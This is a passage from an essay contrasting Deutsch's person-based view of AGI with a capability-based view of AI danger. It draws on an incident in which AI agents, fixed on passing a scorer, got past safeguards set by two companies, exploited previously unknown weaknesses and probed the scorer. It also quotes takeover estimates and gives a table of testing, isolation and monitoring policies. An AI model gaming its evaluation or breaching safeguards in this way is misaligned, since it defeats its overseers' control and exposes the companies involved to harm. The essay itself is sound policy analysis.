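To do serious harm, a system has to be good at something that matters, have access to the means of doing it, and pursue an aim its owners did not intend. It does not have to be a person or create explanations, just as a virus can kill millions without having any ideas. Deutsch's distinction may be right about who deserves rights and still be the wrong way to sort systems by danger. The capability sense of AGI is more useful for that purpose, but even it is too narrow, because a system could be skilled enough with computers to be dangerous and still be useless at most other things.

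The incident also provides a little evidence about the claim that creativity forced into one channel fails when it meets unforeseen difficulties. Although the agents concentrated on passing a test, they got past obstacles that two companies had put in their way. OpenAI says some of the weaknesses the agents exploited were previously unknown.

But a Popperian can find evidence of limits in the same records. Most of the agents had the correct answers early on. They carried on for days because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the extra effort, coordination and risk did not improve their scores. The agents ran experiments on the scorer, yet kept working on their mistaken assumption. A critical rationalist would say that they were good at solving problems within a framework but poor at criticising it.

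From this a Popperian could predict that such systems will find more weaknesses of kinds that people already understand, but will fail when defenders come up with something truly new. If so, people can win a long contest, provided that nothing irreversible happens in a short one. This prediction is less safe to rely on than it was a year ago, because trained systems have since produced new proofs.

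Cotra is more pessimistic than the joint report. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators adds that it might be the last major warning we get. These are personal judgements, and there is no scale for checking the 50 per cent. Deutsch told Pinker that such numbers describe what is in somebody's head, and that it is better to discuss what would happen if someone built a computer that did a particular thing. This is good advice, and the July incident is a real case to apply it to.

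### What each view recommends

Deutsch's advice for tools is nearly the opposite of his advice for persons. He would have developers test and restrict a tool, but he warns that testing an AGI while creating it could be immoral. He shares Alan Turing's expectation that we will know an AGI when we see one, so developers who are unsure would get little help from him. People who judge systems by competence can act without settling whether a system is a tool or a person. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

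The table's entries on liability for tools and for dangerous systems in general are inferred from each view, since none of these people states a rule.

| | Present AI as a tool (Deutsch and Pinker) | AGI as a person (Deutsch) | Any system able to do serious harm (METR and OpenAI after the incident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Agree on a safety standard for each use and build to it | Avoid testing during its creation | Let outsiders investigate incidents and their causes in training |
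| Restriction | Keep it from people who would misuse it | Only the laws that bind everyone | Isolate and monitor it, and slow development if safeguards fall behind |
| Liability | Its makers or users | The AGI itself, for example through fines | Its developer, even if nobody ordered the harm |
| Rights | None | Full human rights | A separate question |
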